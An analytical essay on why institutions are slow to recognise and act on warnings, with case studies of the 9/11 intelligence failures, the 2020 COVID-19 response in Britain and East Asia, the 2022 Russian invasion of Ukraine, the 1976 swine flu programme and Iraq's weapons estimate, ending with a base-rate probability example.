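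Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, enrolled at a Minnesota flight school in August. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. Local FBI agents suspected he planned to hijack an aircraft and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought the evidence linking him to a foreign terrorist group was too weak for a warrant. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up", the supervisor there replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent told him this was not going to happen.

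### Scattered evidence and disbelief

Stalin received the reports and rejected them, but no one did the same with the evidence about Mihdhar and Hazmi. The analysts and agents who missed the connection did not have all the facts, and the first person to read the main cables together with some idea of what to look for understood them immediately. Betts's explanation, that leaders disbelieve warnings, therefore fits the failure to act on the general threat better than the failure to uncover the plot.

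Recognition latency is hard to measure here because it depends on whose delay is counted. The US government had arguably held adequate evidence on Mihdhar since January 2000 and took more than nineteen months to act on it, while the one analyst took about three days to get from the cable to the watchlist. More persuasive warnings would not have shortened the rest of the delay. The agencies needed somebody with access to all their files and the job of reading them.

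In Moussaoui's case, the Minneapolis agents had an interpretation that turned out to be close to the truth, but headquarters did not believe it, partly because it lacked a fact that another government could have supplied. Tenet came nearest to connecting the general threat with the specific case. He had followed the threat reports all summer, and on 23 August he received a briefing on Moussaoui headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He told the Commission that he saw no connection to al-Qaeda at the time and regarded it as an FBI case.

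### The Commission's four failures

The Commission sorted what went wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The 9/11 Commission Report found a failure of imagination, meaning that officials did not picture an attack of this kind or size. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air travel, considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 but judged it unlikely because hijackers who killed themselves could not negotiate the release of prisoners. Even Clarke, in his note of 4 September, asked Rice to imagine hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

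The Commission recommended making imagination routine. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, American intelligence developed a method against surprise attack, in which analysts work out how an enemy might strike, list the telltale signs, watch for them and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied it to aircraft. If it had, suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets would probably have been on the list, and the people Tenet's staff briefed would have seen why Moussaoui's arrest mattered. This is the Commission's best argument, because the method does not require anyone to guess the plot in advance. The Commission may overestimate how well the method would have worked, however, since Clarke estimated that there were at least tens of thousands of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists.

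The policy failure was that neither president considered many options between firing cruise missiles and invading Afghanistan, and invasion seemed inconceivable. General Hugh Shelton, the country's top military officer, developed up to 13 strike options but recommended none. On capabilities, the Commission found that the government was using Cold War institutions against a new kind of enemy. The military's air defence planners, for example, prepared only for hijacked aircraft coming from overseas.

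The management failures that the Commission identified include the failure to bring the scattered evidence together. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician to make them work as a team. When the Commission asked who had been responsible for the Mihdhar case, the CIA's head of operations answered that everyone involved had been responsible.

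### Zegart's explanation

Zegart, a political scientist, thinks the inquiries established what went wrong but not why. She argues that the intelligence agencies failed to adapt after the Soviet Union collapsed because of three weaknesses. Their cultures were resistant to new technology and new tasks, their promotion systems rewarded people for staying within their own agency, and American intelligence was structured so that nobody had the power to match resources to priorities.

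The CIA had never been in the habit of putting al-Qaeda suspects on the watchlist and had no formal training or settled process for it, which explains its failure to list them better than carelessness does. One employee told investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to list suspects.

Zegart reports that the FBI made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but on the day of the attacks only 6 per cent of its personnel worked on it. New agents got more time for holidays than for counterterrorism training, and the bureau's computers could not search case files for the words "flight training school".

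Washington already knew of these problems. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. By Zegart's count, the government fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268. In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), she attributes the lack of reform to the nature of bureaucracies, the self-interest of presidents, legislators and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government.

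She also counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, while the Commission counted ten. Hindsight biases these counts, as it does the count of warnings to Stalin, and the longer list is not necessarily better. It is also hard to know whether the neglected reforms would have mattered in these cases.

December 1999 is a more serious difficulty for her account. Jordan had arrested 16 people planning bombings for the millennium, and a customs officer in Washington State had caught Ahmed Ressam with a car carrying explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks the same badly organised agencies cooperated. The FBI, which usually told the White House almost nothing about its cases, briefed cabinet members in person, and Clarke's interagency group met daily. Afterwards the FBI went back to sharing very little.

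The way the agencies were organised therefore made sharing depend on a level of alarm that officials could not sustain, and that they did not reach over the domestic threat in 2001. The two kinds of warning were related, because if senior officials had really expected an attack inside the United States, they would probably have demanded to see what the field offices had. Zegart's point still holds in a narrower form, since well-organised agencies would have pooled the evidence even if no one at the top had been frightened.

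### What speed could have changed

Gorton asked Clarke whether there was "the remotest chance" that adopting all his proposals on 26 January 2001 would have prevented the attacks, and Clarke said no. His strategy paper had allowed three to five years to reduce al-Qaeda to a remnant, and Rice told Bush that the new strategy would take about three. Hazmi had already been in the United States for a year when Clarke wrote his memo. Neither saving the 222 days nor recognising the threat instantly in January 2001 would have left enough time for the campaign in Afghanistan. Recognition after the embassy bombings of August 1998 would have left 37 months, which is barely enough even on Rice's estimate.

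The Commission lists domestic security steps that officials could have identified if they had seriously examined suicide hijacking, such as longer no-fly lists, searches of passengers already flagged by computer screening, and new instructions to aircrew. Some would have taken only weeks. Officials did not propose them because they expected the attack to come overseas. The failure to recognise the threat at home, rather than slow decision-making, therefore held back domestic defence, though it is uncertain whether half-finished measures would have stopped all nineteen hijackers or only some of them.

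A faster decision could have gained only days to stop the plot. If the FBI had begun a full search for Mihdhar and Hazmi on 21 August, it would have had three weeks before the attacks. Both men were using their real names, and the Commission thinks the FBI might have found them with more resources and a different approach, though it would also have needed luck.

Sharing the evidence earlier would have gained much more time, because the FBI could have looked for the two men in California from January 2000. Putting them on a watchlist would probably not have been enough, since neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda coped when the United States refused entry to some of its operatives. Watching them might have led to others. Detaining them in the summer of 2001 could have derailed the plan, and the agencies could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. Assembling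 the evidence was the slowest stage, and faster decisions would not have made up for that delay.

Moussaoui's case depended on one fact, that he had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. The FBI's London office asked the British about him on 21 August, but they did not prioritise the request over many others. British intelligence learned of his attendance on 13 September and told the Americans the same day.

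## COVID-19, January to March 2020

On 31 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan, in central China, announced that 27 people in the city had pneumonia of unknown origin. The cause was a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, and the disease became known as COVID-19. Twelve weeks after the announcement, the British government ordered people to stay at home. By late April 2021 the disease had killed more than three million people worldwide.

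No planners were hiding their intentions in this case, and from late January most of the important evidence was public. The fullest chronology is in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the report of a review that World Health Organization (WHO) member states requested.

### From a cluster to an emergency

Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases in December 2019, and on 30 December the city's health commission sent its hospitals two urgent notices. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. WHO heard of the outbreak that day from its own office in China, from a machine translation on a disease-reporting website, and from Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, whose staff had seen the news and emailed to ask for more information.

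| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists' genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's Emergency Committee meets and disagrees; Wuhan locks down on the 23rd |
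| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |
| 9–17 March | Italy, Spain and France order people to stay at home |
| 16 March | The UK government advises people to avoid social contact |
| 23 March | The UK government orders a lockdown |

On 30 January, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert. An outbreak may qualify if it meets two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it risks spreading internationally, or it risks leading to restrictions on travel or trade. A committee of experts advises WHO's director-general, but he makes the declaration himself. The committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January. The director-general then travelled to China,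 and a week after the split the committee met again and recommended declaring an emergency.

The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the conditions for an international emergency by the first meeting of WHO's Emergency Committee. It also criticises how WHO described the risk before then. WHO had warned that the virus might pass between people, but it followed its usual practice of basing advice on the balance of existing evidence. The Panel says WHO should have told governments to assume transmission until there was evidence against it. That is a sensible default for a new respiratory virus, although it would also raise the alarm over clusters that die out.

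The Panel said the declaration took too long, according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. An earlier declaration might have changed little, though, because most governments did almost nothing when the actual one came.

### The lost month

The committee that recommended the declaration thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response. Most waited until March, when they had widespread cases of their own or their hospitals were filling, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

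It gives two reasons. Governments did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences remained uncertain, "wait and see" looked cheaper than acting. Most of this is recognition latency, but not knowing how to respond is a separate problem that will slow a government even after it is convinced.

Waiting also limited the evidence. At first countries tested mainly people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so most of the cases they found outside China had a link to China. An official could reasonably conclude from those figures that the virus was not spreading locally, when hardly anyone was looking for local spread. American intelligence had made a similar mistake in 1950, when it collected little information about North Korea because it did not believe an attack was coming.

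When WHO declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January, governments had some reason to wait. WHO had declared five earlier emergencies since 2009, and none had required rich countries to shut down daily life. SARS, a related coronavirus, had caused alarm in 2003 and then died out after 8,096 known cases. Officials also remembered expensive false alarms such as the American swine flu programme of 1976. But the new virus was passing between people in at least five countries, and the Chinese government had sealed off a city of about 11 million to stop it. That combination was rare enough to justify buying tests and tracing contacts each time it occurred, though it was much weaker evidence for closing schools and businesses.

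The Panel concluded that the pandemic was preventable. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), it based this on low death tolls in several countries that acted immediately after the declaration. Those results show that a country could keep its own epidemic small. They are weaker evidence that the world could have stopped the virus, because that would have required nearly every country to do the same, including poor ones with few tests.

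### What a week costs

If infections double every 3.5 days, an unchecked epidemic quadruples in a week. After *d* days it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/*T*, where *T* is the doubling time in days. Small differences in *T* soon produce large differences in the epidemic's size.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | In two weeks | In four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 645 times |
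| 3.5 days | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 5.5 days | 2.4 times | 6 times | 34 times |

These figures assume that people keep mixing as usual and that few are immune, which was roughly true in most countries until mid-March.

In an epidemic, a four-day delay more than doubles the number of infections, whenever it happens. When the threat is fixed, as at Pearl Harbor, delay does no harm until too little time remains to prepare. Japan's force of six carriers would have been the same size whenever Admiral Kimmel came to believe in an air raid. If he had believed in it on 1 December instead of 27 November, he would still have had time to man the guns.

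By that arithmetic, a day lost in deciding does as much harm as a day lost in recognising the threat, but slow recognition is more dangerous because the usual evidence of harm arrives late. People who die of COVID-19 typically die about three weeks after infection, and three weeks at this rate is six doublings. A government that waits for deaths before accepting the threat faces an epidemic about 64 times as large as when those people were infected. Officials who already accept the threat know that infections are rising while they argue, and can have staff draw up plans.

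The best responses also stop working as cases multiply. A small team can trace the contacts of 50 patients, but not of 50,000. The Panel found that countries that introduced contact tracing when the virus was already widespread often failed to catch up and abandoned it. The main options left were then lockdowns and other restrictions on everybody, which ministers were slower to accept.

Early case and death counts are also misleadingly small. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that around 12 March the country had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. People were "really not able to conceptualise", he said, how quickly exponential growth would turn such numbers into very large ones.

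### Britain's seven weeks

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings outside scientists together to advise ministers, first met on 22 January, according to *Volume II* of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions (Hallett, 2025). Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, published the report in November 2025. In the accompanying statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". Like the Panel, she called February a lost month.

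In her account, the warning signs were there once scientists knew that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than official figures showed and had spread beyond the country. All four governments knew their own worst-case estimate, in which up to 80 per cent of the population caught the virus and very many died. They carried on at much the same pace, accepting the threat on paper without budgeting for it.

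Hallett attributes the delay partly to misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that a mandatory lockdown was already unavoidable by the time anyone considered one. The assurances had much the same effect as General Zeira's promise of ample warning in 1973, since ministers who thought there was a working plan had less reason to examine the threat.

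Ministers also received advice that understated the speed of the epidemic. On 18 March, two days after the government had asked people to avoid social contact, Whitty sent the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a paper on London, since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. London had 800 intensive care beds, with just over 100 already holding COVID-19 patients, and the paper estimated that the beds would be full in 15 days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, and the paper assumed a doubling every five to six days. If the true figure was three days, the beds would fill in nine. According to the paper, SAGE would need two to three weeks to learn whether the measures of 16 March were working, so on the faster estimate the beds would be full before then.

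Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later told a parliamentary committee that SAGE changed its advice because the doubling time proved to be three days "instead of six or seven". He dated the correction to the middle of March. The blog julesandjames (2023) quotes his testimony, but argues in another post that SAGE's minutes place the correction on 23 March. Whitty's paper fits the later date better, because it still used the slow figure on 18 March. The later date also fits better with HuffPost UK's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*, which complains that Imperial College London's influential modelling paper of 16 March assumed a doubling time of over five days, and that faster estimates took a long time to reach ministers.

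How much of the delay was in recognition and how much in decision depends on when advisers got the doubling time right. If they had it right in mid-March, ministers then took about a week to act on it, and that week was decision latency. If they corrected it only on 23 March, the government locked down on the day it learned how fast the epidemic was growing. In that case, much of the last week was also a delay in recognition, and the scientists share responsibility for it with the ministers.

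### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The percentage came from the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and a paper by Knock and colleagues. They fitted a transmission model to the epidemic as it happened, then ran it again with earlier restrictions. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the model's total deaths from the actual total.

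In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that the Inquiry's executive summary was misleadingly certain in saying that modelling "has established" the reduction. The regulator had also checked with Ferguson what the model changed. The model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He said the main report had used more careful wording, and that Hallett's conclusion about the timing of the lockdown rested on all the evidence, of which the model was one part.

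Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object to the model itself. They argue that it depends on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have responded to earlier restrictions, and that it mixes the effect of the law with that of voluntary changes, which had begun before 23 March. They also complain that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study, but this looks mistaken, because the Knock paper appeared in a scientific journal in 2021. A writer for UnHerd (2025) accuses the Inquiry of ignoring published research on whether lockdowns reduced mortality at all.

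The point about voluntary changes is the strongest of these, and the simple arithmetic above supports it. If infections were quadrupling every week, taking every measure a week earlier should have prevented about three-quarters of the deaths. The modellers estimated about half, as one would expect if infections had been slightly less than doubling in a week. People were probably already cutting their contacts, and infections that reached hospitals and care homes may not have fallen in step with the rest. Either way, acting a week earlier in March would probably have prevented fewer deaths than the fourfold rule suggests.

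The regulator's discovery about the model also changes the meaning of the 23,000 figure. To produce the modelled result, the government would have had to announce the voluntary measures on 9 March, and so accept the scale of the threat before then. A government that stayed unconvinced until 16 March and then locked down immediately would have saved fewer lives than the model suggests. The estimate therefore combines deaths from being convinced late with deaths from the week's delay between the voluntary measures and the lockdown, though most readers attributed all of them to that delay. Nobody has published a reliable way to separate the two.

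### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea had the same public information as Britain and used it sooner. On 31 December, the day its disease control agency wrote to WHO, Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. It recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January. A week later, when the country had a handful of cases, its officials asked medical companies to develop tests, and the regulator approved the first on 4 February. The country had a large outbreak in the city of Daegu later that month, but controlled it with mass testing and contact tracing and never imposed a national lockdown.

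One explanation for why Taiwan and South Korea recognised the threat quickly is that their officials remembered earlier coronavirus outbreaks and needed little persuading that another had begun. SARS had infected hundreds of people in Taiwan in 2003. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it caused 185 cases and 38 deaths and cost about $2.6 billion in lost tourism. The Panel writes that SARS left a "permanent mark" on the most affected Asian countries.

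The rival explanation is that these countries had the right laws, organisations and supplies, so they could respond quickly once they decided to. After SARS, governments in the region set up clear chains of command for epidemics and put health protection under new central agencies. After MERS, South Korea gave its regulator power to approve tests in an emergency and gave contact tracers access to phone and payment records. Countries without such arrangements had to improvise. Many countries had run down the stockpiles they built after the influenza pandemic of 2009. In early February WHO's director-general warned that masks and protective suits would take four to six months to arrive.

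Taiwan began inspecting aircraft from Wuhan on the day the city reported 27 cases of pneumonia. Memory of SARS explains this better than laws or stockpiles do. Neither can prompt officials to act on such a report the same day, and health agencies elsewhere had the authority to do the same. The inspections were also cheap enough to repeat after every such report, including false alarms. Wohlstetter had recommended this kind of modest response to ambiguous warnings in her study of Pearl Harbor.

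South Korea's experience gives more support to the second explanation. Its emergency approval process probably saved weeks, and without tests and tracing, the Daegu outbreak could have forced a lockdown no matter how early officials had become worried. But someone still had to request the tests when there were only a few cases, and the law did not require it.

Evidence from other countries suggests that capacity was not enough. Two international exercises scored countries on their preparedness before the pandemic, and the Panel found that the rankings did not predict how countries performed. The United States had the highest total on one of them, the Global Health Security Index, though it scored zero for public confidence in government. But the Panel suggests that the scores may have measured the wrong kind of capacity, because they gave too little weight to leadership, trust and the ability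 to adapt fast.

Memory of SARS seems to have helped countries contain COVID-19 without being necessary or sufficient. SARS killed more than 40 people in Canada, but Canada did not contain COVID-19 as East Asian countries did. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and did contain COVID-19. It acted in March, when its case numbers were still low, and the sea gave it some protection.

Comparing countries cannot fully separate the effects of memory and law, because the governments that remembered SARS and MERS most vividly had also rewritten their rules in response to those outbreaks. The sequence of events in each place is better evidence. It suggests that memory led Taiwan to respond earlier, and that preparation made South Korea's response effective once it had started.

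### Before and after 16 March

According to Hallett, the UK's governments had received clear and compelling advice by mid-March that inaction would cost an unconscionable number of lives. The measures announced on 16 March are the best outward sign that ministers accepted this, though some in Downing Street had become alarmed a few days earlier. The advice on speed was still wrong.

If the evidence was adequate on 30 January, recognition took 46 days. A sceptic might say it became adequate only on 21 February, when Italian doctors found an outbreak in Lombardy among people with no link to China, in which case recognition took 24 days. The decision to lock down took another seven days, so recognition was much the longer stage on either count. Whether it was the stage that mattered depends on the outcome in question.

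If ministers had ordered the lockdown on 16 March, fewer people would have died, probably thousands fewer. A lockdown was already necessary by then, because the epidemic was too large for milder measures to be safe.

Earlier acceptance could have changed more. If ministers had been convinced on 21 February and had taken ten days to agree on the measures they actually announced on 16 March, the measures would have begun two weeks earlier. By the simple rule, there would have been a sixteenth as many infections when they began, or about a quarter as many with the growth implied by the 48 per cent estimate. Hallett thinks that if those measures had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. "Conceivably" is about as strong a word as the evidence allows, because people would have had to comply with unpopular restrictions when hardly anyone in the country had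 died, and infected travellers would have kept arriving.

February would have been a late start for a response like South Korea's. The Inquiry found that flawed planning before 2020 had left Britain with a testing and tracing system that was inadequate for a pandemic. If officials had been convinced on 30 January, they would have had about six weeks to expand it, which might have been enough to slow the epidemic but probably not to contain it. They could not have obtained enough protective equipment in that time if delivery took four to six months. Implementation was the slow stage for those supplies, and ministers could not have shortened it much in January.

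If a lockdown could have been avoided at all, ministers would therefore have had to accept the threat sooner. Cutting a day of delay at any point between January and 23 March would have helped reduce deaths, and far more of the delay came before ministers were convinced than after. They could also have shortened some of the later delay without being convinced any sooner. Hallett criticises all four governments for having no lockdown plans, which officials could have drawn up in February while their superiors still doubted that a lockdown would be needed.

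The same ministers were slow again in the autumn, when they had less excuse for doubt. Scientists had predicted a second wave, and testing was much better. The Inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the lockdown that began on 5 November, or even made it unnecessary. Some ministers may have hoped the second wave would be milder than the first. But they had seen the virus fill hospitals in April, so most of the delay that autumn was in deciding to act rather than in accepting the threat.

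## When the warning was believed

Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa, the attacks on Israel, 11 September and COVID-19 are famous because the disaster happened. A list of such failures cannot show how often institutions disbelieve warnings, or how often they are right to, because it leaves out any false warnings the same officials dismissed.

The list also leaves out warnings that officials believed. Some of these are hard to classify even afterwards, because if no attack comes, either the warning was false or the preparations deterred the enemy. The Israeli alert of May 1973 is still disputed for this reason. A few well-documented cases cannot establish how common such warnings are, but they help to show the benefits and drawbacks of believing a warning early.

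### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

About four months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Washington had accepted that an invasion was probable. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, traces the American concern to April 2021, when Russian troops gathered near the border. In September, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that Russia's annual exercise with Belarus was unusually large and involved a different mix of forces. In mid-October, advisers showed President Joe Biden a detailed picture drawn from intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. The advisers expected Russia to attack on several fronts in winter, capture Kyiv within days and remove the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Some in the administration thought Russia was only trying to intimidate Ukraine, but Biden's team prepared for the worst.

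| Date | What American officials did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 October 2021 | Biden told the British, French, German and Italian leaders | Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible |
| 2 November | Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told Zelensky | Zelensky thought the information too vague |
| Mid-November | Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors | Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her; France and Germany did not |
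| 3 December | Officials gave the Washington Post satellite images and an estimate of up to 175,000 troops | The warning became public |
| 12 January 2022 | William Burns, the CIA director, told Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv | Zelensky still avoided a public mobilisation |
| 10 February | Intelligence agencies told the White House to expect an attack around 16 or 17 February | The attack came a week later than that |

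French and German officials asked what Russia would gain, and argued that it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had there. Other allies took the build-up for an exercise or a bluff. Some worried that a strong NATO reaction would provoke the attack. Several pointed out that the Ukrainians had doubts too. The false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war also hurt the Americans' credibility. *Operation Overshare* (2022), a critical account in Harper's of the disclosure campaign, describes American and British spies as having spent nearly two decades "in the doghouse" over those claims.

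Zelensky reasoned that if the danger were so urgent, the United States would have sent better weapons sooner. He also feared that public alarm would wreck the economy and that full mobilisation would let President Vladimir Putin claim that Ukraine was starting a fight. Those fears gave him reasons not to act even if he believed the warning, and as with Stalin, it is hard to tell how far they shaped his belief.

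The doubters had most of the same facts as Washington. Everyone could see the troops, which Russia did little to hide (The Intercept, 2022). Putin's intentions were harder to judge, and the Americans were reluctant to share their evidence of them because it might expose their sources. When Ukraine's foreign minister pressed for details in November, he got none. But Ukraine's own military intelligence largely agreed with the Americans. Its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly in November that Russia would attack in January or February, so Zelensky was choosing between assessments within his own government.

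The French and Germans were right that the Russian force was too small to occupy Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, later said his services had expected conquest to carry a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. They wrongly assumed that Putin saw the cost too, much as Stalin had assumed that Hitler would not open a second front. The Americans foresaw the attack but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall.

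Washington believed the warning early, which gave it time to prepare. Officials from several agencies wrote plans for outcomes ranging from a show of force to the occupation of most of Ukraine, and the Treasury prepared sanctions. A military cyber team went to Kyiv in December to look for Russian intrusions in Ukrainian networks. On 2 February Biden approved sending about 2,000 troops to Germany and Poland, and the Pentagon moved another 1,000 from Germany to Romania. Officials also exposed Russian schemes before Russia could carry them out, including a plan to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity as a pretext for war.

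Washington also persuaded allies who doubted the threat to prepare for it anyway. After about a month of briefings, the allies agreed to disagree about the intelligence and to start planning in case it was correct. LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, quotes Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, describing this as a trade in which the Americans would take diplomacy seriously if the allies took the planning seriously. Because planning had already begun, the allies' continued doubt delayed their response less.

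None of this prevented the invasion. Burns had returned from Moscow in early November believing that Putin had already made up his mind. A former American intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, argues that the warning succeeded but the response failed, because governments waited until after the attack to impose the heaviest sanctions and greatly increase arms deliveries. His point about weapons is fair, but his point about sanctions is weaker, because a government that imposes its threatened punishment in advance has less left to threaten. Washington was also trying to avoid a war with Russia, which limited what it would do however firmly it believed the warning.

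If Zelensky had believed Blinken in November, Ukraine would have had more than three months to mobilise and to strengthen the northern approaches to Kyiv. Its commanders expected the main attack in the east. Kyiv held anyway, so believing the warning would probably have reduced Ukraine's losses in the first weeks without changing the outcome there. It would also have brought three months of the economic panic Zelensky feared.

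### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus normally found in pigs. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, the deadliest influenza pandemic known. In *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) attribute the alarm to the severity of the 1918 pandemic and to evidence that pandemics came in cycles. Tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. Most cases were mild, with one or two deaths, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the man who was then director of the federal institute for infectious diseases. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns.

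Laboratories of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the virus in February. On 10 March the government's immunisation advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible and recommended vaccination. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, proposed a plan to the secretary of health, and by the end of the month President Gerald Ford had announced that the government would offer the vaccine to everyone in the country. The government took about a month to recognise the threat and about two weeks to decide on a response.

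*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives a practical reason for the hurry. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. The roosters were due for slaughter, after which production could not have resumed for several months. Sencer's memo offered cheaper options, such as leaving vaccination to the market or buying vaccine only for groups the government already served, but he argued that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

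The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries, so injections began only on 1 October. Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The system that Sencer's agency had set up to detect side effects found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kills. No pandemic had come by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme.

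*Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of vaccine fears, reports about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases among 45 million. Later studies of influenza vaccines have found a smaller risk or no proven link. The programme's budget was $137 million.

The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977 and commissioned a study of what had gone wrong, published as *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978). Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public had been small, perhaps even positive, because millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time. They admitted that nobody had good information on this. The damage was clearer among doctors, journalists and politicians, most of whom remembered a fiasco, and among the officials responsible, whose voices still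 cracked when they discussed it more than a year later.

The effect on trust is hard to trace much further. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, studied the vaccine campaign during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Officials had paid careful attention to the lessons of 1976, but the public's view of the vaccine's safety still differed from the government's message. This does not show that people were still reacting to the 1976 programme.

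Historians and participants disagree about whether the government should have vaccinated so early. In *Reflections*, a chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that "no pandemic" had always been more likely, and that Sencer had heard this from almost everybody he consulted. Sencer and his superior at the health department were proud of refusing to give Ford a probability. A pandemic therefore remained "possible" as the summer passed without any cases, and Ford had no grounds for changing course.

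Neustadt and Fineberg also think Sencer combined two decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed a decision on the eggs within weeks, but the government could have produced the vaccine and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak, before injecting anyone. In March, one of its advisers had proposed stockpiling. Sencer and Millar reply that influenza would have spread faster than any vaccination campaign. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist whose laboratory developed the vaccine strain, also defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

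The main disagreement is therefore about how long it would have taken to plan and carry out vaccination. Some sceptical state officials claimed they could have done both within two months of a second outbreak. The actual programme took ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population, so their estimate seems optimistic, though people would have been more willing to get vaccinated if others were falling ill.

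### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found none of the stockpiles the estimate had described.

The agencies had reasons to expect the worst. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that its nuclear programme was much further along than American analysts had realised. Because they had underestimated Iraq once, the analysts set a low standard of proof. They treated ambiguous purchases as evidence of weapons and missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Nearly everything they had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. Critics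 think the Bush administration would have gone to war anyway, in which case the estimate mattered more for winning support than for making the decision.

### How much one signal should change

Suppose that a particular threat is real on 1 per cent of the occasions when an institution looks for it. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior, or base rate. Suppose also that a certain signal appears 90 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. Most people would guess that the signal makes the threat very likely. In fact the chance that the threat is real is

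(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8 per cent.

It is easier to see why by counting 10,000 occasions, on 100 of which the threat is real.

| Signals received | Occasions with a real threat | Occasions with no threat | Chance the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 10 | 88% |

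False signals outnumber true ones because they have many more occasions to occur. An official who dismisses every signal is right eleven times out of twelve, but he also dismisses every real threat.

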